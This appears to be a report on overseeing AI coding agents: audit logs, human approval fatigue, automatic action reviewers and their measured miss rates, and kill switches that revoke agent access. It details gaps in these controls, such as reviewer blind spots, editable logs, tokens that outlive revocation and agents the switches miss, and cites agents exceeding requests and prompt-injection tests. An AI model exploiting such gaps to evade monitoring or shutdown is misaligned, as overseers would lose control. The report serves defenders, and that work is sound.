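Claude Code normally acts under the developer's identity, so the server that receives a push may record only the developer's account. An action event from the same moment in the agent's own records can show whether the developer or the agent made the push. That event shares an identifier with the approval event, so an investigator can match the two.

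#### Gaps in coverage

If a Claude Code session uses an API key or a third-party cloud, its events identify the installation and the session but not the person. An administrator can use managed settings to attach a name to each user's events. A developer, or even a downloaded project, can turn off the export of events unless the managed settings lock that choice. Changes to the export settings take effect only when the developer next starts Claude Code, so turning on logging during an incident doesn't log sessions already running.

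Enterprise customers can also retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' machines, including prompts, responses and tool calls. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, but an organisation can set a shorter period. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, they don't cover sessions that use a Console API key or a third-party cloud, or sessions that run in Anthropic's own cloud.

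Anthropic captures transcripts from requests that reach its servers. These transcripts show what the user asked and what the model returned, but "not what occurred on the device". If the agent starts a script that later deletes files, the transcript may contain only the command that started it. An investigator would need the computer's security log to see the rest.

### What Codex records

OpenAI says Codex can export similar events through OpenTelemetry, including prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and network requests that Codex allowed or blocked. OpenAI's security team combines these with alerts from security software on employees' machines. The alert shows that a process started or a file changed, and the Codex log shows what the user had asked for and who or what approved the action. An AI agent makes the first assessment and passes it to the team.

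The weak point is that users may control the export. OpenAI's guide to managed configuration puts its sample telemetry settings among the managed defaults, which users can change during a session. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide by a security company, suggests working around this by adding a hook to the administrator's requirements.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI's compliance tools record Codex sessions on users' own machines. PromptArmor's guide, published on 3 May 2026, quotes OpenAI as saying that its Compliance API doesn't cover local use. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that signing in through the company workspace makes Codex activity available in its compliance logs, and it published settings that include those for the command-line version. OpenAI's account is newer and first-hand, but it doesn't expressly say that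 local sessions are covered. An organisation can check by running a harmless command locally and searching for it in the compliance logs.

The first two records are harder to find. The managed configuration guide doesn't describe a log of policy edits, and OpenAI's published examples of exported events don't include an event showing which requirements were in force. Codex shows a summary of its configuration at startup, which an administrator can use to check a machine, but the summary isn't a lasting record. A company that uses Codex should keep its requirements files under version control and record each deployment. Those records show what the company meant to apply, but not what a particular session received.

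### What GitHub's repository history adds

Every edit in Copilot's policy repository creates a commit that shows the old and new text. If the enterprise requires a pull request (a proposed change that others can review), GitHub also shows who proposed the change, who approved it and when it was merged. A pull request records the reasons for a change better than most settings pages do, because people discuss the change next to the text.

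The author's name in a commit is weak evidence of who changed a setting, because Git takes it from the configuration of whoever made the commit. The account that pushed or merged the change is better evidence. Someone with enough access can also rewrite a branch's history, so the enterprise should block rewrites on the policy branch.

The repository covers only one of the four records. It doesn't show which version a developer's Copilot had downloaded, whether the developer approved a command, or what the command did. It also leaves out policies that administrators deliver through device management or as a file on the machine. An enterprise that relies on Copilot's approval prompts should run a test session and check which of these events reach its logs, because the policy's commit history can look complete without them.

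### A push at 14:20

Suppose that at 14:00 an administrator saves a rule in Anthropic's web console that requires approval for pushes to production. A developer's Claude Code session last checked for new settings at 13:55 and will check again at 14:55. The developer has a rule that allows pushes, so at 14:20 the agent pushes without asking.

| Time | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55 | The session checks for settings and finds nothing new | No event, because nothing changed |
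| 14:00 | The administrator saves the new rule | Audit event for the policy change |
| 14:20 | The agent pushes to production | Approval event labelled "config", action event, and the server's record of the push |
| 14:55 | The session receives the new rule | `managed_settings_resolved` event marked "change" |

Someone who has only the policy log and the server's record of the push sees a rule logged at 14:00 and a push 20 minutes later. They would naturally but wrongly conclude that either the developer approved the push or the agent got past the rule.

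The approval event rules out the first explanation, since "config" means that nobody answered a prompt. It doesn't rule out the second, because a badly written rule that failed to match the command would produce the same label. The event at 14:55 shows that the session was still using the old policy at 14:20, which settles the question. If the organisation had turned on digests, it could also confirm which version that was. Without that event, an investigator could say only that the old policy may still have been in force.

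The times come from different computers, whose clocks may differ slightly. A small difference could change the apparent order of events that were close together, but here the push came 35 minutes before the session received the rule.

The delay can also make a mistake last longer than the policy log shows. Suppose an administrator accidentally deletes an existing rule at 14:00 and restores it at 14:10. A session that checks at 14:05 receives the policy without the rule and keeps that version until 15:05. The log shows a ten-minute gap, but that session runs without the rule for an hour. After restoring a rule, an administrator should therefore look for sessions that received the faulty version and restart them.

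### Who should be able to alter the log

No person or agent should be able to edit a log of their own actions. For an agent, this means sending the log off the machine it runs on. If a hook writes the log to the developer's home directory, the agent can usually edit it. Even an agent with no intent to deceive might delete the log while clearing up old files.

The person who changes the policy often controls the log too, and has a more obvious motive to alter it, especially if relaxing a rule led to an incident. Claude Code's export settings can be part of the managed policy, so someone who can relax a rule there can also turn off the events that would show the effect. In Claude Enterprise, the primary owner can edit the managed settings and is also the person who enables the Compliance API. It would be safer for a separate security team to run the system that receives the events, with an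 alert when a machine in use stops sending them.

In organisations that use only Anthropic's developer console, an administrator can turn off the Compliance API, and Anthropic can't later recover most activity from the time it was off. As a useful safeguard, the feed still records the change and who made it. Every request to the Compliance API also leaves a record, so the security team can see who has been reading the logs.

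Some keys for Anthropic's Compliance API can permanently delete chats and files, and a program that only copies records doesn't need that permission. Anthropic makes the API read-only in the version for government customers, so a stolen key can't change anything in the organisation.

#### Append-only storage

Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or delete existing ones before a set date. This protects the log from an administrator who wants to hide a change, and from an attacker who takes over the administrator's account. Anthropic also recommends storing a hash of each exported record. A hash is a code calculated from the record's contents, so altering the record changes its hash. The organisation should store the hashes separately from the records, because someone who could edit both could alter a record and replace its hash to match.

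Neither measure helps with an event that never arrived. Claude Code numbers its events within each run, so a missing number can point to a lost event, but Anthropic provides the numbers for sorting, not as proof of completeness. The Compliance API gives no total count or checksum. Anthropic suggests logging where each export started and ended and how many records it copied.

The main drawback of append-only storage is that it also keeps mistakes. If a developer pastes a password into a prompt and the organisation logs prompts, the password stays in the log until the retention period ends. Personal data creates a similar problem when someone has a right to have it deleted. A sensible compromise is to put policy changes, approvals and basic facts about actions in append-only storage, and to keep prompts and full commands elsewhere for a shorter time. Any legal duty to keep logs sets the minimum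 retention period for the records it covers.

#### Two people for one change

A log shows that somebody relaxed a rule only after the change has been made. If a second person has to approve the change first, a careless or dishonest administrator can't relax the rule alone. Copilot's policy repository can enforce this if the enterprise requires a review before every merge.

Anthropic has a similar process for credentials that Claude Code sessions use to reach outside services. An owner sends a teammate a one-time link, the teammate submits the credential, and it stays inactive until an owner enables it. According to Anthropic, the feed records the submission and the activation as separate events, with the person responsible for each. Anthropic says the link is meant to let a teammate help without holding the owner role. It isn't clear whether the process stops an owner from adding a credential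 alone, so it may be more of a convenience than a control.

Two-person approval takes time and requires someone to be available at night and on weekends. It should apply only to loosening settings and restarting agents, because otherwise it can delay the change that would stop an incident. An emergency exception may still be necessary, and the log should mark it so that somebody reviews it the next day.

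The second person also has to understand the effect of the change. A reviewer who sees only an edit to one source of Claude Code's settings could easily miss that it displaces the rules in another. Showing the reviewer the combined policy before and after the change would make this much easier to spot.

### What a recorded click proves

An approval record shows which account approved an action, and sometimes from where, but it doesn't prove who was at the keyboard, because people share accounts and leave laptops unlocked. The sample record in Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* includes the user's email address, account number, network address and browser or app. Claude Code's approval events include the email address and account when the developer has signed in with a Claude account. An organisation that needs stronger proof can make the approver sign in again with a physical security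 key, though doing this for every command would be impractical.

The scope of an approval can also be unclear. Claude Code uses the label "user_temporary" both when someone approves one action and when someone approves file edits for the rest of the session. In a terminal session, later edits under the broader approval are labeled "config". In sessions run from a script or another program, Anthropic says those later edits are also labeled "user_temporary", so ten entries with that label could represent ten decisions or one.

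The command that ran may differ from the one that was approved, because the process that grants permission can rewrite a tool call. If detailed logging is on, the logs record both versions, and an investigator should compare them before blaming the approver.

No log records whether the approver understood the request. Claude Code's optional tracing, a beta feature, measures how long each tool call waited for a decision. If someone approved a long command after one second, they almost certainly didn't read it. A five-minute wait proves very little, since the person may have been doing something else.

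## How well approval works, and the move from human to automatic review

A log can show that somebody approved an action, but approval is only useful if people notice dangerous requests. Three studies published in 2026, one by Anthropic and two by independent researchers, tested whether they do. In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI moved many approvals from people to automatic reviewers. Most of the evidence on how well those reviewers work comes from the companies themselves.

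### How often people say yes

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published both figures to explain a feature that replaces the prompts, and gave no sample size for either.

Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive reviewer would accept nearly all of them. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than other requests. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, which has nothing to do with safety.

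Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Similarly, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, a rule that covers almost any program.

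Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not its contents. The analysis can't measure how often approval works, because nobody reports the occasions when it does.

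### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, as The Decoder reported. Users also interrupted the agent while it was working more often, with the rate rising from about 5% to 9% of turns.

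The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, reports that the approval figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. It also includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked rather than from growing trust.

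The two trends together suggest that experienced users check fewer actions in advance and rely more on stepping in. Stepping in works for a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, if someone is watching, but not for a single command that deletes a database. The study doesn't show how many interruptions prevented harm, since people interrupt an agent for many ordinary reasons, such as adding a detail they forgot.

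### Whether reviewers catch dangerous requests

In the largest controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

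The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen many prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The independent studies found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for,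 such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

| Study | Reviewers using ordinary prompts | Bad requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People probably find bad requests more easily when there are many of them, which would explain much of the gap. But the tasks and the reviewers also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this. Anthropic's test is closest to real coding work, where dangerous requests are rare. But its testers weren't protecting their own code, and a developer with a production database at stake would probably take more care. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for that developer, but it is evidence that a prompt gives little protection when the person answering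 has no strong reason to read it.

#### Better prompts and fewer prompts

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether a better approval prompt helps. For example, an agent might be allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but copy the full invoice data into a report and ask to send it. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer whose prompt shows only the last step has no reason to refuse.

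With this kind of prompt, reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. That fell to 43.3% when they could see the exact details of the tool call, and to 32.5% when they could also see the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. A fourth version summarised the combined effect of those steps next to the buttons, and reviewers approved 24.2%. The study had only 20 people for each version. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance, so the evidence for giving reviewers more information is stronger than the evidence for any particular layout.

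Because the summary took time to read, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. An organisation can accept these drawbacks for a few important actions but not for every command.

Seeing fewer prompts did not help people catch more in Yan's study. In one version of the simulated day, a model handled the eight actions it classified as safe and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users blocked 53.9% of those seven, a slightly smaller share than users who had to answer all 18 prompts. However, the study took about 11 minutes, too short to test the fatigue of a working day.

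In a third version, participants wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them, and the group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions overall. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and people may not decide any better when the request arrives.

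### How auto mode reviews an action

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 extended this default to interactive sessions on the other plans. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

Anthropic calls the automatic reviewer a classifier because it sorts actions into those that may run and those that may not. Claude Code first checks each action against the permission rules. If no rule settles the matter, most read-only actions and edits in the working directory run without review, while shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and most file changes elsewhere go to the classifier.

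The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's own messages so that a plausible but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user has already agreed, can't affect the classifier's decision. It also withholds tool results to keep out hostile text from files and web pages. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

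The classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages or the tool results, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing the alternatives. Adding the messages and results made the classifier worse at catching excessive actions. With only the tool calls, it caught the most excessive actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

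Anthropic now applies this description only to requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many newer sessions, a server reviews the actions as part of the agent's normal requests to the model.

As Anthropic first described it, the classifier works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully and can allow the action.

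When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user again. Both limits are fixed. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If Claude Code reaches a limit in a script with no user to prompt, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. An earlier version ended the process at that point, which was safer for an agent that kept trying to do something forbidden.

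These limits help when an agent persists after a refusal, but not when the classifier approves a dangerous action on the first attempt.

### How often auto mode is wrong

A reviewer can err by blocking a harmless action or allowing a dangerous one. Anthropic measured these two kinds of error on separate sets of actions, and its engineering account reports results for the quick first stage alone and for both stages together.

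| Actions tested | Mistake | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode usable, since few people would tolerate a reviewer that blocks one harmless action in 12. But it does this partly by letting through a larger share of dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from about nine misses in only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

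In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. A stronger model may not solve this, because users' instructions often don't specify what they would accept, whereas a person at the keyboard can refuse an action directly.

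Newer tests had similar results. The 89% result against the paid testers means auto mode missed 11% of commands that Anthropic itself describes as clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past it. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo kept some attacks secret from Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the company had only fixed the examples it knew about.

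Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

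For careful reviewers, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI released its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. A second agent answers most of the requests that would otherwise have stopped the session to wait for a person. The agent's sandbox and the rules on when it must ask stay the same, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Actions that the sandbox already permits get no review, so an overly broad sandbox lets more actions go unreviewed.

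Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. Codex sends it a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning, and the reviewer can look things up before deciding. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to hostile text and the agent's own explanations. Neither company has published a test that isolates this difference, so it isn't clear which design is better.

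On invented test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only certain types of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious. They give no sample sizes. They also caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

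In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on, so the reviewer stopped a large share of the attacks. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so this result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. OpenAI updated Auto-review after the test but before the results were published.

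Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer also checks the retry and may deny it again.

#### Requiring automatic review

An administrator can require the automatic reviewer with two lines in Codex's requirements file:

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request"]
allowed_approvals_reviewers = ["auto_review"]
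```

The first line rules out the `never` policy, which would leave the reviewer with nothing to check. The second removes manual approval. If the administrator adds `"user"` to the second list, each user can choose whether to approve actions manually. According to OpenAI, an administrator can also give the reviewer instructions from the organisation, such as which destinations the organisation trusts, and these override a user's instructions.

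Requiring automatic review makes sense where people would otherwise approve everything or ask for full access, but it is a poor choice for a team whose members review requests carefully.

### What still reaches a person

In Claude Code, explicit ask rules still prompt the user for approval in auto mode. They matter more there than in Manual mode because the classifier allows some actions that a team may want to check. By default, it lets the agent push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main branch. It still checks the contents of the push and separately evaluates branches with names like "production".

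An ask rule matches only the usual form of a command, so it could miss some pushes. Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the full command. A review requirement on the server that holds the code is even more dependable, because it applies however the push was made.

Organisations can also give the classifier rules in ordinary language. A developer's exception or a specific request from the user can override an organisation's `soft_deny` rule, but not a `hard_deny` rule. A model still has to interpret the `hard_deny` rule, so an action that must never happen needs a deny rule in the managed settings.

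In Codex, by contrast, the automatic reviewer may answer the prompts that command rules require. OpenAI keeps one group of requests for people to decide, those to let the agent operate a new application on the user's computer. An organisation that uses Auto-review but wants a person to approve releases should require that approval in the release system.

### Illustration: 100 prompts a day or three

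The figures in this example are invented, though the catch rates are close to those in the studies. An agent makes 100 requests each working day. Dana answers all of them and spends 16 seconds on each, or about 27 minutes a day. Her colleague Lee answers only the three that concern releases, deletions of live data or messages to customers. He spends five minutes on each, or 15 minutes a day.

Over a year, the agent makes 20 dangerous requests. Dana sees all of them and catches 14%, or about three. Lee sees only certain kinds of request and catches 60% of the dangerous ones he sees. If he sees 12 of the 20, he catches about seven, and the eight he doesn't see run without a check.

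Lee does better despite seeing only 3% of the requests, but only because somebody chose the three kinds well. If only four of the dangerous requests fell into those kinds, he would catch two, fewer than Dana. He also has to be as attentive as the example assumes, and Yan's study shows that a shorter list doesn't guarantee this attention.

If an automatic reviewer handles the other 97 requests and catches 83% of the dangerous ones, it stops about seven of the eight that Lee never sees. Lee and the reviewer together then catch about 14 of the 20 dangerous requests, and about six still get through. A sandbox or a missing credential would have to stop at least some of those.

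### What a person should have to approve

The advantage of requiring approval for every action is that nobody has to predict which ones will be dangerous. A harmless-looking step can complete a harmful sequence, as in the invoice example, and a careful person may notice the problem. In Yan's study, the people asked to approve each action also blocked the most. But few people stay careful for a whole day, and those who tire of the prompts may turn them off. The approach suits a short session with an unfamiliar agent, or a single risky job such as changing a live database.

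The argument for requiring approval only for a few irreversible actions is that reviewers have limited attention and should use it where a mistake can't be undone. With three requests a day, a reviewer has time to read a full explanation of each. But someone has to draw up the list of actions, and tools don't always fit neatly into it. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, and a ban on a category failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Harm can also build up through steps that aren't on the list. The best remedy is to require approval at the point where data leaves the organisation or a change becomes permanent, and to show the reviewer what led up to it.

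Automatic review is appealing because it isn't subject to fatigue and interrupts people far less. In Anthropic's test, its catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The most serious objection is that a model with a blind spot may miss the same kind of action for every customer, whereas a careless person's misses are more or less random. An attacker can also look for that blind spot in advance. There is less independent evidence for automatic review than for human review, and its vendors benefit commercially when agents run longer without stopping.

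For most teams, it makes sense to use automatic review for routine work and explicit rules requiring human approval for the few actions that nobody could undo. This is clearly better than bypassing permissions, as many users were already doing. A team whose members do read every request should keep doing so for production systems, since the published miss rates give little reason to switch to automatic review there.

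## Kill switches that revoke an agent's access: Okta, Microsoft and CrowdStrike

Some dangerous actions will get past both people and automatic reviewers, and the organisation then needs to stop the agent. Okta and Microsoft offer switches that stop an agent from signing in to the services it works with. CrowdStrike, a security company, has a switch that acts mainly on the agent's connection to its model. An agent can keep working for an hour or more after an Okta or Microsoft switch is used, because of how access tokens work.

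### How an agent proves its identity

An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, stores each agent's identity as a record in a directory. To use a service, the agent presents a credential, such as a secret key, to the identity provider. If the credential is correct and the record is active, the provider issues an access token, which the agent attaches to each request to the service. According to Microsoft, an agent typically needs a separate token for each service.

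The service then has to check the token. Entra ID issues self-contained tokens, which carry their own permissions, expiry time and digital signature, so the service can check them without contacting the provider. Other systems use reference tokens, which contain none of this information, so the service has to check with the provider what each one permits.

Disabling an agent's record stops the provider from issuing new tokens, but a self-contained token the agent already holds still looks valid to the service. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security company ERNW, puts the delay before access ends in Entra ID at up to 90 minutes for ordinary tokens.

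### Expiry, revocation and rechecking

The simplest way for an agent's access to end is for its token to expire, which happens even if nobody notices a problem. Shorter token lifetimes end access sooner, but the agent has to renew its token more often, and any fault in renewal interrupts its work. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for Entra ID and abandoned them as a general solution because they made its services less reliable.

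OAuth 2.0, the usual framework for access tokens, has a Token Revocation standard that lets a program ask the provider to cancel a token before it expires. ERNW points out that this request goes only to the provider. A service that checks self-contained tokens itself is not notified of the cancellation.

The companion standard, Token Introspection, lets a service check with the provider whether a token is still active. A revocation then takes effect at the service's next check. But each check requires an extra request, which Microsoft considers too burdensome at its scale. Entra ID supports neither standard.

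Microsoft instead uses continuous access evaluation, which follows the OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile standard. The provider notifies services of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account, and those services can then reject a token that would otherwise still be valid.

### Example: an agent disabled at 12:05

Suppose an identity provider issues a 60-minute token at 12:00 to an agent that calls a customer database every ten seconds. An administrator disables the agent at 12:05. If the database service doesn't recheck the token, the agent keeps its access for another 55 minutes, long enough for 330 calls.

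| How the service handles the token | When access ends | Calls after 12:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it until it expires | 13:00 | 330 |
| Receives a cancellation message after five minutes | 12:10 | 30 |
| Accepts it until it expires, but tokens last only ten minutes | 12:10 | 30 |
| Asks the provider before every call | At the next call | 0 |

The last row assumes that the provider reports a disabled agent's tokens as inactive. The first row depends partly on when the agent last renewed its token. If it had done so at 12:04, it would have had 59 minutes left, enough for 354 calls. An emergency plan should therefore allow for the full lifetime of a token. If that is too long, the administrator also needs a way to block the agent at the database or on the network.

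### How much continuous evaluation covers

ERNW tested continuous access evaluation with user accounts, not agents. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect, only 33 supported the feature. It found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which controls cloud systems, or Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. An agent that repairs cloud systems could well need both services.

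Where the feature worked, cancellation usually took 10 to 40 seconds in SharePoint and Teams and up to five minutes in Exchange, Microsoft's email service. These times are approximate because ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event. The program that requests a token also has to opt in, and Microsoft's own programs often didn't.

Tokens with this protection can last up to 28 hours because Microsoft can cancel them early, which makes a missed cancellation much more serious. In ERNW's sample, seven of the 33 services issued these long-lived tokens. ERNW recommends shortening them with a sign-in frequency rule, but an undated Microsoft post lists that control as unavailable for agent identities.

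Coverage for applications is narrower still, applying only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data, from applications whose developers have opted in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Disabling or deleting the application's record triggers a cancellation, as does a high risk rating. An administrator can also trigger one by marking the application as compromised, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

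Entra ID stores agent identities and applications as the same type of record, so early cancellation may also work for agents, but Microsoft's page doesn't mention agents. An administrator can check by disabling a test agent and timing how long its requests keep succeeding.

### Okta: three records disabled by hand

Okta's switch is manual. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Okta says the agent can't get new tokens once all three are off. Somebody in a hurry could easily stop after the first, so it would be safer to put the steps in a script. The script should also revoke existing tokens, because Okta's procedure leaves them valid until they expire.

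Okta's marketing makes broader claims. It advertises an "instant kill switch" with containment "across every system". Elsewhere, Okta claims that Universal Logout for AI Agents, a feature the support article doesn't mention, can "instantly revoke all access tokens". In its datasheet, Okta (2026) claims only that deactivation prevents new token requests and future authorizations. Customers should plan around the support article until they have tested the broader claims with their own services.

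The procedure is for one agent at a time, but if several agents or applications share an authorization server, disabling that server would presumably cut them all off. This is a good reason to give a high-risk agent its own server. Okta's article doesn't explain how to reverse the procedure or which administrators can carry it out. Okta says it logs every tool call, access attempt and authorization decision.

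### Microsoft: one agent, one blueprint or all of them

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable either a single agent or a blueprint, the template from which an organisation creates similar agents. In Microsoft's example, a company has a separate sales assistant for each region and can stop them all by disabling their shared blueprint.

To stop every agent that has an agent identity, an administrator uses Conditional Access, a set of rules that Entra ID checks before it issues a token. Microsoft provides three policies, which block:

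- agents that use their own identities
- agents that have their own user accounts
- people who sign in to agents, including agents that act on their behalf

Administrators who follow Microsoft's instructions create each policy in report-only mode, which shows what the policy would have blocked but doesn't block anything. This mode is useful for testing but not in an emergency. An organisation should create and test the policies beforehand so that somebody only has to switch them on during an incident.

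#### Who can disable and re-enable

Disabling an agent or blueprint in the admin center requires the Agent ID Administrator role or a higher one, and the policies require a Conditional Access Administrator. An agent's sponsor, a business representative who answers for its purpose, can also disable it. Under Microsoft's documentation, sponsors could previously re-enable agents too, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to that documentation, shows that Microsoft removed this power in September. A sponsor now needs the agent's technical owner or an administrator to restart it.

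A software company may publish one blueprint that many customers use. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, disabling that blueprint with the "Disable in all tenants" button (a tenant is one organisation's directory) can make the customers' agents fail.

Deleting a blueprint is a poor way to stop its agents in an emergency. Microsoft warns that Entra ID may take hours or days to delete them. An administrator then has 30 days to restore them, but only one at a time. The audit log attributes the agents' deletions to a background task, so an investigator has to look for the blueprint's deletion to find out who was responsible.

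#### Agents that the switch can miss

Some older agents have no agent identity because Microsoft's tools registered them as ordinary applications. The agent controls don't apply to them, so an administrator who turns on all three policies may believe every agent has stopped while these keep running. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with Copilot Studio, one of those tools, to agent identities. Until the move is complete, an organisation needs a list of the agents still registered as applications.

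Microsoft also warns that when an agent identity is unavailable, some of its products may fail, while others may fall back to an ordinary application identity without the agent-specific controls. An agent could therefore keep running under that other identity after an administrator uses the switch, so the administrator should check the sign-in logs for ordinary applications as well as those for agents.

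### CrowdStrike: what exists and what is planned

CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. In its press release, CrowdStrike claims the switch can stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers each action, and CrowdStrike says the audit trail records each one.

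The release says the switch stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (a computer such as an employee's laptop). EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) says the available version blocks an agent's access to its model through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike has given no date for stopping the agent's process on the endpoint. It is also still developing wider controls for cloud systems, identities, business applications and browsers.

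It is less clear whether the relaunch block and the network cut are available yet. The press release doesn't describe either as planned, but a post by CrowdStrike (2026) describes the launch as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. A customer should ask to see both working before including them in an emergency plan.

The gateway version has no effect on an agent that reaches its model by another route. It also leaves the agent's tokens valid, so any program the agent has already started can keep using them. Its advantage over the Okta and Microsoft switches is that it stops the agent from making new decisions without waiting for a token to expire.

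With CrowdStrike's kill switch, a person has to decide both to cut an agent off and to reinstate it, according to Subin (2026) in *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*. The switch doesn't delete the agent's code.

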